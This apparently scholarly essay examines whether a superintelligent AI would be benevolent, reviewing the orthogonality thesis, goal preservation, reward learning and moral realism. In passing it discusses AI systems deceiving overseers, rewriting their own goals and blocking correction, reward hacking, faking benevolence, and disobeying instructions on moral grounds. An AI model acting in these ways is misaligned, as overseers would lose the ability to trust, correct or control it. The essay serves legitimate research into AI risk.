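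The person making paperclips for money in this thought experiment is still motivated by ordinary human goals, and perhaps a mind needs such goals to be intelligent at all. Armstrong tries to answer this objection by putting the worker and the employer into one machine. The worker is a human-level AI that wants to survive or to receive a reward. The employer can be a very simple program that measures progress toward some goal and rewards or punishes the worker accordingly. The whole machine then pursues whatever the employer measures. This seems possible at human level, but a much cleverer worker might deceive its employer. Armstrong concedes that a similar argument, in which a committee of human-level AI systems checks a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee.

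Another of his arguments avoids the problem of a rebellious worker. His "Oracle" is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone could build one, a human-level AI with any goal could ask it what each decision would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would make a superintelligent system with that goal. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that nobody can build an Oracle, or that accurate predictions become unavailable when the asker has the wrong goal. The human-level AI would also need to think of good questions, but it could ask the Oracle for help with that.

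Armstrong also considers what would follow if there were a goal that no highly intelligent system could have. A human society that badly wanted to build a system with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years, enormous resources and a deep knowledge of AI. Such a failure is conceivable, but it would need an explanation.

### Designs without a separate goal

The construction works because the imagined agent keeps its goal in a separate part, and not every mind is built that way. Armstrong acknowledges that neural networks and humans have no clear utility function that someone could take out and replace. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn facts and values together from human writing.

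If this is true of language models, it limits what the construction tells us about the systems companies now build, but it does not refute the weak form of the thesis. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the claim is about at least one possible agent, not every design. He gives AIXI-tl as an example of a design that does restrict goals. This theoretical agent can care only about its sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, and not directly about whether there are diamonds in the world.

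Defenders of the thesis have described other agents mathematically, whose goals can be chosen freely, but these agents need absurd amounts of computing power. The most advanced design that Yudkowsky mentions, from around 2017, can reason about its own reasoning, but its running time grows roughly as 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the problem. Someone could still argue that only benevolent agents have practical versions. Yudkowsky answers that nobody has given a reason to expect this, which is fair but doesn't rule it out.

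The restriction might also work against people. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gives some significant probability to only certain goals surviving when a powerful AI reflects on and retrains itself. Goals friendly to humans might not be among them. Christiano's reason is that an AI might be able to check its retraining only for goals about its sensory data. If friendly goals could not survive, the thesis would be false, and the result would be worse for us than if it were true.

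### Whether "every dimension" includes morality

Someone might object that an AI with no concern for others has not surpassed us on every dimension, because it has not surpassed us morally. The reply depends on what it means to surpass us morally.

If it means moral skill, a dominant system has at least as much of it as we do. Dung points out that such a system might be the best in the world at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers and still have no wish to act on the answers. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a sense of humour. A superintelligence could predict exactly which jokes we would find funny without being amused by any of them.

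If the moral dimension means caring itself, dominance includes benevolence by definition, and we learn nothing from that about which systems people will build. The paperclip system in the example above would no longer count as dominating us, however far ahead it was in science, strategy and persuasion, but it would still choose plan B.

Yudkowsky makes the same reply to philosophers who define "intelligence" to include good ends. He argues that if a machine can enclose a star with solar collectors, whether we call it intelligent doesn't matter for our safety. This definition can even make people complacent. Someone who has heard that a superintelligence must be benevolent may see an AI win at every test of skill and conclude that it is benevolent, though nobody has tested for that.

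A better objection is that a mind cannot have moral skill without caring, either because a real moral judgement always motivates or because, as the philosopher Peter Railton suggests, a mind learns to respond to moral reasons as it learns everything else. This is a claim about how minds work, so the choice of definition does not settle it.

Human history offers weak evidence that capability and benevolence go together. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left. But many of them, including Einstein, were Jewish and had to fear for themselves, so their departure doesn't clearly show moral insight. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard,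 the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who became a terrorist.

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and benevolence among people would be weak evidence about machines. Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains would look nearly identical side by side. People inherit the same basic emotions, so we cannot learn from them how intelligence would affect a mind that lacks those emotions.

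### Why a system would keep its goal

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who reject Bostrom's argument, say that humans can reconsider their goals, so a superintelligence that began by wanting paperclips should be able to do so too. Dung accepts that it would have the ability but doubts that it would have a motive to use it.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. He argues that Gandhi would refuse it because Gandhi does not want people to die and knows that they will if he takes it. Dung's summary of his argument uses the more ordinary case of a football player who wants his team to win. If that desire changed, the player might join the other side, which would make his original team less likely to win.

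Suppose the paperclip system must choose between plans A and B every year for ten years, and it could first replace its goal with human welfare. If it keeps its goal, it will choose B each time and make 9,000 paperclips. If it changes its goal, it will choose A each time and make 1,000, while welfare rises by 50 instead of falling by 80. The system can predict all of this correctly, but it makes the decision while its goal is still to make paperclips, so it prefers 9,000 to 1,000 and keeps that goal.

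A benevolent system would reason the same way. It would compare a gain of 50 in welfare with a loss of 80 and refuse to become a paperclip maximiser. Goal preservation therefore makes the starting goal matter more, whether that goal is good or bad.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when this argument holds. They studied agents that could rewrite any part of themselves at any time. Such an agent will leave its goal alone if it meets two conditions: it must foresee how a change to itself would affect its later actions, and it must judge the future by the goal it has now. If we ignore any discount for later years, the difference between judging by the present goal and judging by the future one is this:

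Present goal: U₁(year 1) + U₁(year 2) + U₁(year 3) + …

Future goals: U₁(year 1) + U₂(year 2) + U₃(year 3) + …

An agent that uses the second sum has a reason to give itself an easy goal. Everitt and colleagues describe an AI that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal. It could make every outcome count as a perfect score, and then it would only have to stop anyone from changing the goal back. An agent that used the first sum would see that this change would make it lose chess games. An agent that fails to foresee the effects of changing itself may accidentally lose its goal.

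*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* likewise ties the argument to an agent that cares only about maximising one function and is intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function. A real AI might not meet both conditions. Greater capability should help with the prediction, but it does not by itself make an agent care about only one thing.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that giving up a goal is not instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Once it has given up a goal, it no longer needs to take the means to it, so it never fails to do what is required.

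A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. The critic argues that this was irrational, because on the first day she still wanted a blue wall and knew she had to press the button to get one. She does nothing wrong by leaving the wall alone on the second day, since she no longer cares about it.

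The critic seems right about any agent that plans for later outcomes, because keeping its goal is a means to those outcomes. The disagreement also affects predictions less than it might seem to. Southan agrees in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. His argument also gives a paperclip maximiser that abandons paperclips no reason to choose benevolence.

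Bostrom himself lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- It might want others to trust it. An agent could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it.
- Others might have preferences about its goals, which it has reason to satisfy or to frustrate.
- It might already want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.
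- Part of its goal might cost more to store than it is worth, because the situation in which it would matter is so unlikely.

The first two could give a powerful AI a reason to become benevolent toward people, if people could check its goals and had something it wanted. That reason weakens as the capability gap grows and people have less to offer. It would also be strongest before the AI became benevolent, when an AI that could fake benevolence might find that easier than changing its goals.

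### Whether human changes of mind count against this

People revise their goals, often on reflection. Dung offers two replies. We could say that a person's final goals are basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Or we could say that humans are different, because reasoning may shape our final goals in a way it does not shape an AI's.

The first reply is hard to accept. If our only final goals were biological drives, a parent's love for a child and a hunger striker's concern for justice would both have to serve some drive, yet the hunger striker seems to put justice above food. The first reply would also mean that humans have almost no benevolence in the sense used here. The second reply is more plausible, but it depends on how the AI works, so it cannot cover every possible system.

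Bostrom suggests that some changes in people's goals are less of a problem than they appear. We often do not know exactly what our final goals are, so what looks like a change may be the discovery of a goal we already had. Someone who decides to have a child may not care much about children beforehand but may expect to love this one for its own sake. If that person already wanted to become someone who loves a child, they had a reason to adopt the new goal.

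People's values also drift through habit, age and the company they keep, without any decision to change them, and an AI that kept learning might drift too. The argument for goal preservation implies that such a system would have a reason to resist any drift it noticed, but it might not be able to. The drift could make it more or less concerned for others.

### The argument from reinforcement learning

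Dung says that most of his case consists of answers to objections. His positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Dung notes that developers use some form of it on most leading AI systems, including commercial language models, which learn first from text and then from people's ratings of their answers.

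The developer chooses the reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour. For almost any such rule, training can produce a system that excels at earning the reward. The same kind of learning can teach a program to collect points in a video game or to do something far more useful. Dung takes the reward function to determine the system's final goal, using "goal" loosely to describe patterns in behaviour. If so, training already shows that a system's goal can vary independently of how well the system pursues it.

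The clearest examples are systems that earn reward without doing what the developer intended. Some game-playing systems have collected points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game. Such a system may be more skilled than a human, but its skill does not lead it to detect that circling is pointless or to stop for that reason.

A system's goal may not match the reward it was trained on, because the system might learn to pursue something that merely went along with reward during training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses this possibility, with an example of a system that collects keys and ignores the chests they are meant to open. If a system's goal can differ from its reward, developers have less control over its goal than Dung's argument assumes. This doesn't support the hope that skill will bring benevolence, because the unintended goal could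 be as narrow as collecting keys.

The same paper takes a more optimistic view of language models, arguing that they understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. It claims that any current model could explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. This is a reason to doubt that game-playing systems are a good guide to language models. But explaining the mistake shows moral or practical understanding, which Dung argues a system can have without the motive to act on it. The optimistic view needs evidence about what the models do when a bad shortcut is rewarded.

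Dung admits some limits, one of which is that the reward must not come too rarely. Suppose a system gets a reward only after twenty correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. If it chose at random, it would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from. Goals such as curing a disease may be impossible to train directly for this reason. But how often the reward comes has no obvious connection with whether the goal is kind.

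The most important limit is that Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could teach a superintelligence to solve the very wide range of difficult real-world problems it would have to solve. Points in one video game teach a system to play that game, but to learn science, engineering and negotiation, it may need rewards that depend on success at all of them. If only some rewards can produce such broad ability, the goals that come with it are also somewhat restricted.

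This would help the weaker party only if the rewards that work instilled concern for others, rather than just requiring the system to deal with them. A system learning to negotiate needs to predict what the other side wants, but it can earn its reward by outmanoeuvring them. People tend to rate helpful answers highly, so rewarding a system for good ratings may encourage it to be helpful, but it could earn those ratings whether it cared about the people giving them or only about the ratings.

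Dung also doubts that his argument extends beyond reinforcement learning. If a system learned only from examples with the right answers supplied, its final goal is harder to identify, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that such a system cannot have goals at all. A system without goals would lack benevolence, but it might also have no reason of its own to harm anyone.

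## The case that a superintelligence would know what is right and do it

The paperclip system described earlier could correctly say which of its two plans was morally better, and it chose the other one. Some philosophers doubt that a mind could understand morality so well and remain unmoved. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks (moral realism).
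2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Knowing that one ought to do something motivates one to do it, strongly enough to act.
4. The true morality requires benevolence toward the weaker.

If all four are true, a superintelligence must be benevolent toward the weaker. Dung attributes the first three to the mathematician Olle Häggström, who raised them as an objection to the orthogonality thesis but is sceptical of them himself. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it. He adds that the universe would have to be remarkably kind for the laws of nature to guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would try to make things better.

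### Whether a goal can be irrational in itself

Hume thought reason alone could not tell us what to aim at, but Immanuel Kant thought it could, and that a fully rational agent would be moral. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) applies this disagreement to AI. If Hume is right, a superintelligence can learn any number of facts and still want what it wanted before. If Kant is right, learning more should change its desires, and the desires of all rational beings will eventually converge.

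The philosopher David Chalmers points out that on Kant's view, a rapid growth in machine intelligence could bring an equally rapid growth in morality. This would follow only if greater intelligence brought greater rationality in Kant's sense, and that kind of rationality may already include morality. Chalmers leans toward Hume's view but is not certain.

Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and the example is often used to support Kant's side. The man's preference does not rest on any false belief, so if it is irrational, some goals are irrational in themselves. Sacrificing every human life for paperclips might be another such goal, in which case a fully rational AI would give it up. Bostrom replies that the man could still be good at getting what he wants.

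Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the man would not be good even at that. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Sharon Street, Hortense has the same indifference and books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to work against her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her goals seem to change twice a week, but Bostrom himself says that an intelligent agent has a reason to keep its goals stable.

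The example shows that an agent whose goals keep changing will work against itself. But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips every day of the week has no such conflict. Street also describes a person who, every Tuesday, becomes as calm about pain as the Buddha, and Petersen agrees that this person could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without inconsistency.

We may still think Parfit's man is irrational, because pain is just as bad on a Tuesday. But that is a judgement about what matters, and someone can reject it without contradicting himself. Petersen mentions a similar objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks a Caligula wanting as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly consistent. So consistency alone does not make an agent moral.

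### Learning what the goal is

Petersen's main argument starts from the practical problem that nobody can fully specify a complicated goal in advance. Even "make paperclips" leaves many questions open, such as whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation, or paperclips that no people are left to use. Engineers cannot answer every such question beforehand, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal is.

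It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal, because learning requires a standard for telling right answers from wrong ones, and whatever standard a system uses seems to be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, which is too formal to count as a goal. The system would adjust its beliefs, plans and possible versions of its goal until they fitted together. People seem to do something similar, and we think Scrooge has improved, not just changed, when he comes to value good cheer over money.

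Petersen gives the example of a design that Bostrom discusses, in which the system is unsure which of several goals is the right one. It scores each possible world w by averaging over them:

Score of w = Σ P(Uᵢ | w) · Uᵢ(w)

Here Uᵢ(w) is how well the world w does under one candidate goal, and P(Uᵢ | w) is the probability that this goal is the right one, given w.

Suppose a system is unsure which of two possible goals it has: to make as many paperclips as possible, or to make as many as possible that somebody can use. One plan makes 100 usable paperclips, and another makes 900 but leaves nobody alive to use them. If the system thinks there is a 40% chance that every paperclip counts, the harmless plan scores 100 and the deadly one scores 0.4 × 900 = 360. It will choose the harmless plan only if that chance is below one in nine. Being unsure of its goal is therefore not enough, because the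 system must be fairly confident that only usable paperclips count.

Petersen thinks a superintelligence would know what is right and do it because of what it would learn about itself. Software can be copied, split and merged, so there is no sharp line between a system's own future and that of its successors. A coherent system would treat itself and its successors as continuing one project. Petersen extends this backward to the system's designers. If they built it to make paperclips, they presumably wanted paperclips that someone could use. Even a mad scientist who built it for revenge would have been continuing projects that other people began. The system would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, and Petersen says this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

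The step backward, from successors to designers, is the weakest part of the argument. A system has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will affect whether its current goals are met, but it doesn't have the same reason to care what its designers wanted. Similarly, a woman who learns that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm need not become a farmer.

Petersen could reply that she already has other goals, whereas a system still working out its goal may have no better guide than its designers' intentions. But the system will treat those intentions as evidence only if its standard for choosing between goals requires it to, and Petersen admits that how to specify such a standard is a mystery. His argument may therefore describe one way to build a benevolent superintelligence, but it does not show that every superintelligence would be benevolent.

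He also admits that it would not apply to a system with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as maximizing the number of objects of a certain alloy, shape and size. If such a goal could produce a superintelligence, he says, we would still be in serious trouble. Overall, he gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical". Each step seems plausible to him, but they all have to be right. Five independent claims that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being true.

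### Whether there are moral truths for a machine to find

Sekatskaya (2026) revives the realist hope in *Against Coercion* by comparing morality with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove the same theorem all reach the same result. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, she thinks humans and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree about them. She does not claim certainty, because how anyone discovers moral truths is an open question.

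Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, explains why a superintelligence might be better than we are at figuring out what is right. People judge the same choice differently when it is worded differently, and they cannot work out what several moral theories imply all at once. A superintelligence could correct for the wording and compare the theories. It could also keep a complete record of its moral reasoning and search it for inconsistencies. Lu concludes that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence is much more likely than we are to discover them. As we saw, Bostrom accepts something similar.

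Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, but there is no agreed test for a moral claim, which weakens the comparison with mathematics. Lu reports Klincewicz and Frank's warning that an AI that assumes there are moral facts may mistake a bias for one. A system could also reason flawlessly from a bad starting point and arrive at a consistent but terrible morality. More intelligence would help it find inconsistencies, but that morality might not contain any.

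There may also be no moral truths. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that objective moral properties would be unlike anything else we know of, partly because they would have to motivate people, and concluded that they do not exist. Some realists reply that moral facts are ordinary facts, for example about human psychology or social practices.

The realists' reply makes moral truths easier to believe in but also easier to ignore. Häggström supposes that "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, or reducing the total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. A superintelligence could find out whether killing everyone would be bad in either sense and still not care about the Ten Commandments or the total. No one who knew facts of the kind Mackie described could ignore them like this, but such facts are harder to believe in. The argument needs moral truths that both exist and motivate whoever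 knows them.

### What specialists believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, asked about two of the premises. Dung reports the answers of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality. "For" and "against" include people who only lean that way.

| View | For | Against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65% | 26% | 11% |
| Motivational internalism | 41% | 45% | 17% |

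Based on these figures alone, the share of metaethicists who accept both views could be anywhere from 7% to 41%. It would be 41% if every internalist were a realist, and 7% if the two groups overlapped as little as possible. Multiplying 65% by 41% gives 27%, but that would be the correct share only if accepting one view made no difference to the chance of accepting the other.

Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably below 27%. We would expect this if moral facts are easier to believe in when they don't have to motivate anyone.

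The share of specialists who accept a view is also not the probability that it is true. If 27% of doctors recommended a treatment, it would not follow that the treatment had a 27% chance of working. The survey did not cover whether we can know moral truths, although Dung says few philosophers currently defend the view that we cannot. The popularity of realism is not evidence about whether the moral truth favours the weaker.

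### Whether moral knowledge would move a machine

Dung defines the strong version of internalism as the claim that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has a reason or a motivation to do it. The argument works only if the judgment brings motivation, since an agent could have a reason to help people and ignore it.

Many internalists claim only that a moral judgement motivates people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition, since there is no particular reason to expect it to have a normal human psychology, and it might not be rational in the required sense. Many internalists also accept that other motives can override the moral one.

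Dung argues that even the strong version would not make us safe. He considers an "amoralist", such as an excellent professor of moral philosophy who has no wish to do what is right. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that she makes genuine moral judgements. Some say she uses "ought" to mean what other people call obligatory, and others say she has not fully grasped the word.

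The same applies to a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine does not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but not that such a machine is impossible. Similarly, calling people fans of a team only if they want it to win would not make anyone want it to win.

Dung's reply shows that the argument depends on what "know" means. If knowing what is right includes caring about it, moral knowledge motivates, but we cannot assume that a superintelligence would have it just because it is good at predicting, planning and answering moral questions. If knowing does not include caring, a superintelligence probably would have moral knowledge, but that knowledge might not motivate it. The argument works only if the same kind of knowledge both comes with intelligence and motivates.

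A realist could make the bolder claim that understanding a moral truth causes any mind to care about it. If so, a machine that understood morality but was unmoved by it really would be impossible. But no definition of "moral judgement" can show that the claim is true. Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real examples of people who understand morality without caring about it.

Sekatskaya says that recognising an obligation is different from being forced to fulfil it. People can break moral laws, unlike the laws of physics, which is why they can deserve blame. Yet she also says that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective moral values if there are any. Her distinction supports only the weaker conclusion that it ought to, because if freedom includes the ability to do wrong, a free machine has that ability too.

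Lu suggests that a superintelligence could avoid weakness of will, as when someone resolves to be honest and then lies to avoid embarrassment. It could combine its moral conclusions and its intentions into a single goal that no temptation could override. But a machine whose single goal was to make paperclips would be equally immune to temptation, including any temptation to spare people. Lu also lists the intention to do what is right among the capacities in which a superintelligence would surpass us, which assumes the motive that the argument was supposed to prove.

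### If the moral truth does not favour humans

If a superintelligence discovered the moral truth and acted on it, people's survival would depend on what that truth is. Häggström cites a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and we ought to maximize pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would convert our matter too.

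A machine that did this would count our pleasure exactly as much as anyone else's and sacrifice it for a greater total. It would still be benevolent by the definition used here, because our good would be part of its final goal. So the true morality could require both benevolence toward the weaker and their destruction.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way for ourselves and agree to turn the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible). However, Häggström points out that we could arrange this only if we could choose the machine's values. If every superintelligence had to follow the true morality, and that morality demanded the greatest possible total of pleasure, the machine would not leave us the Milky Way.

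The Oxford University Press essay calls it "illicitly anthropocentric" to assume that correct values would be friendly to us. In trying to understand the universe, a superintelligence might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. The essay also argues that attempts to make AI friendly could backfire, because a machine can be reliably friendly only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and feel distress. That understanding would make it a rational agent. If Kant is right, it would then converge on the same values as other rational agents, and these might not include us. A narrower machine might never change its goal. The argument is speculative, but it suggests that moral convergence could remove a benevolence that designers had succeeded in creating.

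Lu gives other examples of goals a superintelligence might adopt, such as spreading intelligence, exploring the universe or stabilising galaxies. Its reasons might be as far beyond us as our morality is beyond ants. These examples don't show that such goals are likely. Most familiar moral theories condemn killing people to make paperclips, and if human moral thinking is roughly right, a superintelligence that followed the moral truth would condemn it too. But people who expect a superintelligence to correct our moral mistakes cannot also be sure that it will agree with us about how important human survival is.

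Dung says that if humanity's extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Even someone who accepts this has a practical problem, because an AI could be mistaken about what is right. Sekatskaya thinks a moral AI would be obliged to disobey instructions that conflict with the moral truth, and she expects it to reject any list of values that treats it as a mere tool. An AI that had made a moral error would disobey just as confidently, and people with less moral skill might be unable to tell which kind they were dealing with.

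### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, do not try to prove that a superintelligence would be good. They argue that the usual case for fearing one uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
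- Therefore, superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

They think both premises are true if we interpret each one charitably. In the premise about losing control, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a goal the system already has been given. The conclusion does not follow if the word changes meaning between the premises.

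Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence throughout the argument. If intelligence is general, they doubt it is compatible with every goal, since a superintelligence could reconsider its goals as people do. If intelligence is only instrumental, they doubt the system would be dangerous. Programs such as AlphaZero play chess far better than people, but they have no information about the world beyond the board and no obvious way to start taking it into account.

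They list four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal despite its general intelligence. Häggström answers each of them.

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It cannot reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that we can |
| It can reflect but does not | It probably would sometimes, though how often might depend on its design |
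| It reflects but never changes its goals | Largely true, except in special situations |
| It changes its goals but does not act on the new ones | Impossible, because a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

His case rests on the third answer, which relies on the earlier argument for goal preservation. He gives an exception to goal preservation in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. If the maximiser refuses, it will be destroyed along with every paperclip its captor finds. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips, not because of any moral insight.

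Müller and Cannon object that this sets an arbitrary limit on what the machine can work out. They imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. People who believe in AI risk readily assume it will realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing all humans is bad.

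Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim does not mean being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The claim that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal, is also false if utility means the number of games the machine wins. If utility means something objective, such as total suffering, the machine can see that the claim is true, but it still needs a reason to care.

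This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. The machine can understand any fact, but it acts only on those that affect its chances of winning. The answer also removes the need for two senses of intelligence. A machine could reflect on goals, understand ethics and predict people's behaviour, and use all these abilities to win at Go. AlphaZero is harmless because its abilities are narrow, and we could broaden them without giving it a different kind of goal.

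Part of Müller and Cannon's criticism still holds. They point out that standard mathematical models of AI give the system a goal it cannot revise. These models therefore cannot show what a mind that could revise its goals would do.

Häggström also concedes that his reasoning is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not look beyond its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never really been its final goal. He admits that this answer assumes a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind, which the Moral Realism Tall Order denies.

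So he has not refuted the realist, and he does not claim to. He thinks we should give the Tall Order a probability between zero and one, which reduces the estimated risk without eliminating it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10% if superintelligences were not automatically ethical. If we use Petersen's 30% for the chance that they are, and assume their ethics would protect us, the risk falls to 7%. Most precautions worth taking against a 10% risk of human extinction are still worth taking at 7%.

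## The case that becoming intelligent brings concern for others

A superintelligence might come to care about others even if nothing guarantees it. Perhaps children learn to care about people as they learn how the world works, and machines could learn in a similar way. If so, most highly capable systems would be benevolent, although someone could still build an exception. This is a claim about what is likely, so evidence about people and existing AI systems counts for or against it.

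### Learning what other people want

*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) asks how a machine could become sensitive to ethical concerns, meaning that it reliably detects what matters ethically and responds appropriately. Railton explores the possibility that there is a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical features, so that removing one ability would damage the other. If engineers instead added ethical sensitivity to a finished general intelligence, someone could remove it without making the system less intelligent.

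He starts with how infants learn. Infants receive little explicit teaching in language, but they hear a lot of speech, predict which sounds will come next and notice when their predictions are wrong. They also have to learn to predict people, who matter more to them than anything else around them. By nine months they can work out someone's goal from what the person does. Later they understand that other people can have desires that differ from their own, hold false beliefs and hide their emotions.

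An infant might begin by assuming that other minds are like her own, but this leads to bad predictions. She predicts better when she represents other people's mental states in their own right. Railton compares this with the way foraging animals learn where places are relative to one another as well as to the animal itself. Infants also watch how people treat third parties and use this to decide whom to imitate. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes harm for no good reason.

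Railton also cites the Good Regulator Theorem from control theory, which holds that controlling a system as well as possible requires a model of it. An AI that worked among people would therefore need a model of what they want. He doesn't think it would need feelings. It could represent someone's distress without being distressed, just as a program can translate a nostalgic line of French poetry without feeling nostalgic.

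However, a system can understand what people want without wanting them to have it. Railton says that an artificial system could engage in a kind of empathy if it modelled other people well and gave their goals "intrinsic weight" when choosing what to do. Modelling people better doesn't make a system give their goals that weight. A good poker player understands what her opponents want and uses that knowledge to take their money. Similarly, better predictions would not change how much weight the system in the earlier paperclip example gave to human welfare.

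Railton's best reply is that building a community takes different dispositions from exploiting one. He accepts that Machiavellian people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others, but they are exploiting a community that other people built. In trust games, where players do better together if they risk relying on each other, Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the selfish strategy that economists call rational. No known human community mostly plays selfishly, and the communities best at expanding their abilities depart most from that strategy. Self-driving cars would likewise learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

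This is a good reason to expect intelligent systems to cooperate, but they could cooperate without being benevolent. The cars don't have to care about each other to share data. A superintelligence could also run thousands of copies of itself and get many of the benefits of a community without including anyone weaker.

Railton suggests that people could negotiate with AI systems and agree on limits that benefit both sides, as we already do with corporations and governments. Such agreements would not require the AI to have feelings, but they offer little protection to a party with nothing to trade. They suit the partially intelligent systems we already have. According to Kiener, in *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022*, these systems are Railton's primary concern, rather than a superintelligence.

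Dung points out that Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. But if the hypothesis implies that a bad superintelligence is very unlikely, it still undermines the argument that AI threatens human survival. Dung thinks a successful objection would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to learn particular abilities. Most of Railton's evidence about infants concerns abilities, such as predicting what people will do.

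### Whether intelligence needs values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* tries to show that intelligence depends on values. Evolution gave animals internal signals that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the berry kills it. The taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it will cause harm. Eyesight similarly picks out dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the background.

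Without such filters, a mind would have too many possibilities to consider. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible games, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all. Language models avoid this by choosing words that plausibly continue the text so far, and they learn what is plausible from human writing.

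The paper argues that plausible text is mostly moral text, because writers usually defend things their readers will accept. A language model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably write "wrong" and almost certainly won't write "a motor sport". The paper gives a probability of zero that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will propose human flesh as a raw material.

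The first half of this argument shows that an intelligent system must be able to tell what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on the goal. AlphaZero, the chess program, considers only a tiny fraction of possible games because it has learned which moves deserve attention, and it learned this without caring about anyone. The values that guide animals are often selfish. A hawk, for example, is very good at seeing what matters to it, but it doesn't care about the welfare of the mice it hunts.

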